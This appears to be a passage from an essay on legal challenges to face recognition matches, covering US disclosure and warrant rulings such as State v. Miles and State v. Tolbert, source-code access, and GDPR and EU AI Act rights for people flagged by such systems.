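In June 2026, New Jersey's Supreme Court narrowed *Arteaga* in a murder case. Police had run a face recognition search on the Instagram profile picture of a man an informant knew as "Fat Daddy". The results included Tybear Miles, and police called him a "positive match" in a report. Even a correct match would have shown only that Miles was the man on Instagram, and no witness identified him as the gunman.

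In *State v. Tybear Miles* (Fasciale, 2026), the court rejects a fixed list of 13 items for disclosure. But prosecutors must disclose which tools the police used and how they used them, and the court expects this to be the minimum in most cases. This disclosure covers the software's name and version, performance figures, the database, the operator, every version of the probe, and the photographs that matched. Obtaining source code or other trade secrets requires a separate argument.

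The four pages Miles had received show why the basic records matter. He ranked eighth of ten in one search, but five pictures of him filled the top five places in another. The searches may have used different probes, galleries or software, and each possibility would give the defence a different argument. The state police had no record of any request in the case, so it wasn't clear who had run the searches.

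Prosecutors said the software was only an investigative tool and that they wouldn't mention it at trial. The court ordered disclosure anyway. The court was right, because otherwise prosecutors could avoid scrutiny of a search by leaving it out of the trial.

A match is harder to challenge when the records no longer exist. In Johnson's case, the State produced one three-page email and said it didn't know which software the police had used. The trial judge offered a postponement, but Johnson, who had already spent a year in jail, declined it and asked for a dismissal. Nazarian held that the judge should have granted the dismissal, because a later trial without the records would have been the same trial "just later". The Maryland ruling isn't binding precedent, but it gives police a strong reason to keep their records.

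### Warrants and arrests

In February 2024, cameras recorded one man shooting another on a Cleveland street. Six days later, detectives watching the area on live cameras saw somebody with a similar build, clothes and walk to the gunman go into a shop. They sent stills from the shop's video to a regional intelligence centre, which used Clearview AI and returned the name of Qeyeon Tolbert. A detective told the judge who issued the search warrant that police had "received an identification" through the "Fusion center", but didn't mention face recognition.

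The centre's report had described its results as leads that investigators must verify. It also stated that nobody should use them in "any court filing", which may have encouraged the omission. Such a disclaimer protects the supplier but makes it harder for the judge to assess the evidence.

The trial court excluded the gun and clothing that police had found in Tolbert's flat. In September 2025, an appeal court reversed that decision because the trial judge hadn't applied the proper test, as Calabrese (2025), in *State v. Tolbert*, explains. The test has two steps:

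1. Did the officer make a false statement knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth? An omission counts if the officer meant it to mislead, or was reckless about whether it would.
2. If so, would the rest of the application still justify the search?

The second step makes these challenges hard to win. Without the match, the application still described the gunman running towards Tolbert's building and a similar man leaving the area days later. The appeal court didn't decide whether that was enough. *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) argues that it wasn't, and adds that the search had returned pictures of several people. By April 2026 the State was appealing in the case again.

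Someone who has already spent time in jail can sue. In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a claim by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had arrested for cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he hadn't been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports the judge's view that the constitution forbids arrests based on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The detective doesn't have immunity at this stage, but Osorio still has to prove his case. The ruling may help less where a witness picked the suspect from a line-up, because police can call that corroboration.

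### Matches as evidence at trial

American prosecutors rarely ask a jury to rely on a face recognition match. In 2021, White and colleagues knew of no case anywhere in which software's one-to-one comparison of two faces had been presented in court as evidence. When prosecutors don't rely on the match, defendants are protected from jurors who might mistake a score for the chance of guilt. But American judges then don't hold the hearing at which they would decide whether the software is reliable enough for a jury. The Ohio court held no such hearing in Tolbert's case because prosecutors didn't ask the jury to rely on the match.

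A New Jersey court had earlier rejected a similar argument about software that compares bullets. The State's expert said he reached his conclusion with an ordinary microscope. But he had changed his mind after using the software, so the court required a hearing on it. The same reasoning could apply to a witness who first saw a suspect's picture because of a face search.

Maryland law allows a face recognition match to help establish probable cause but generally excludes it from the trial. Berman suggests in *Facial Recognition Technology in Maryland Criminal Cases* that the state's rules could guide courts elsewhere.

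### Does the defence need the source code?

Vendors argue that their code is valuable and that competitors could benefit from a leak, while defendants argue that nobody should go to prison because of a program they can't examine. The court in *Arteaga* didn't have to settle this, because the prosecutors never claimed trade secrecy.

In *Miles*, the court adopted a procedure from *State v. Pickett*, a 2021 case about DNA software, for deciding whether a defendant can see secret code. Whoever wants to keep the code secret must first show a good reason. The defendant must then show a "particularized need" for it. The judge considers what experts say, how specific the request is, and whether a protective order could prevent leaks. Miles's lawyer told the court he didn't know whether the code would help, so the judges left the issue open.

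Defendants need an expert to explain what they might find in code they haven't seen. Fasciale also wrote the *Pickett* judgment, describing examination of the source code as "imperative" for judging the DNA software. The argument for examining source code is weaker for face recognition, because the scores depend mostly on the network's weights, which even experts can't interpret. Arteaga's lawyers also asked which facial measurements the software used and how it weighted them, but a modern system probably has no such list.

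A black-box test would usually be more informative. The court could order the police to run the same version, with the same settings, on images chosen by the defence. Suppose an expert makes 200 stills as poor as the one in the case, all showing volunteers who aren't in the gallery, and police reviewers handle them as usual. If the reviewers pass on a name for 60 of them, the jury will know that this process names an innocent person in 30% of searches when the culprit isn't in the gallery. The expert could also rerun the original search without the defendant's photographs, to see whether the reviewers would have picked somebody else.

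The code still matters, because the ordinary programming around the network, which crops pictures and sorts candidates, can contain bugs that an expert could find by reading it. A judge should be more willing to order disclosure of the code if identical searches give different results, or if the vendor can no longer run the old version. In most cases, though, a defendant would gain more from complete output records and a proper test than from the code. If the police have deleted the candidate list, neither the code nor a test can replace it.

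### Shoppers and travellers

*Miles* helps only people whom prosecutors have charged. *In New Jersey, Fair Trials Demand Facial Recognition Disclosure* (Lesley, 2026), written for the privacy group EPIC, raises the question of what protects everyone else. European and British law provides some protection.

Suppose a guard tells a woman to leave a supermarket after a face recognition alert. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its British version, she can ask the shop and its supplier for the personal data they hold about her. They normally have a month to reply, or up to three for a complex request. She should ask for the camera image, the score, the threshold, any watchlist entry about her, and the names of anyone who received it. She should ask quickly, because shops often delete footage after a few weeks.

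The shop's reply can show whether the woman was wrongly put on the watchlist or mistaken for someone else. If the watchlist picture is of her, she can dispute the accusation and ask the shop to delete the entry. If it shows another woman, the software confused them and could do so again on her next visit. The shop will probably refuse to show her a stranger's photograph, so she can't judge the resemblance, but she could ask the shop to replace a poor watchlist picture or raise the match threshold.

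She can also object to the processing, and a shop that relies on its own "legitimate interests" must then stop unless it has compelling grounds. But a camera has to scan her face before it can recognise her as someone to ignore. An objection therefore works better for removing a watchlist entry than for preventing future scans.

Police can refuse all or part of an access request to protect an investigation. The person can then complain to the data protection regulator. Someone who was photographed in custody by British police but was not convicted may achieve more by asking for the photograph to be deleted, since deletion removes their face from future searches.

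The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Britain relaxed this rule in 2025 but kept tighter limits for sensitive data, which includes face templates. A shop or police force can usually answer that a person made the decision. The woman could challenge that claim by asking how many alerts the guard had rejected. If he had acted on all 300 he received, his review was probably a formality.

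When the restriction does apply, the person can ask for an explanation of the logic involved. In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a credit-scoring case that providing a complicated formula isn't enough. It also ruled that a company claiming trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides what to disclose. For a face match, the two images, the score, the threshold and the reviewer's reasons would explain the result far better than a formula.

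Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation even when a person made the final decision. It covers decisions that are based on high-risk systems and significantly affect someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or rights. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right may be of little use until the postponed rules for high-risk systems apply. National law can also restrict the right, which doesn't specifically require the organisation to disclose the score or the candidate list. A police force might reply only that software suggested a name and an officer confirmed it, which would give the person almost no information.

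A traveller at a passport gate gets even less from Article 86, because the Act's list of high-risk systems excludes software that only verifies a claimed identity. A gate that rejects a traveller also usually just sends them to an officer. If that officer refuses entry to the EU's Schengen area, the traveller must receive written reasons and can appeal. A traveller whom gates keep rejecting could ask for the gate's photograph and score, if the border agency still has them, but a new passport with a recent photo may solve the problem sooner.
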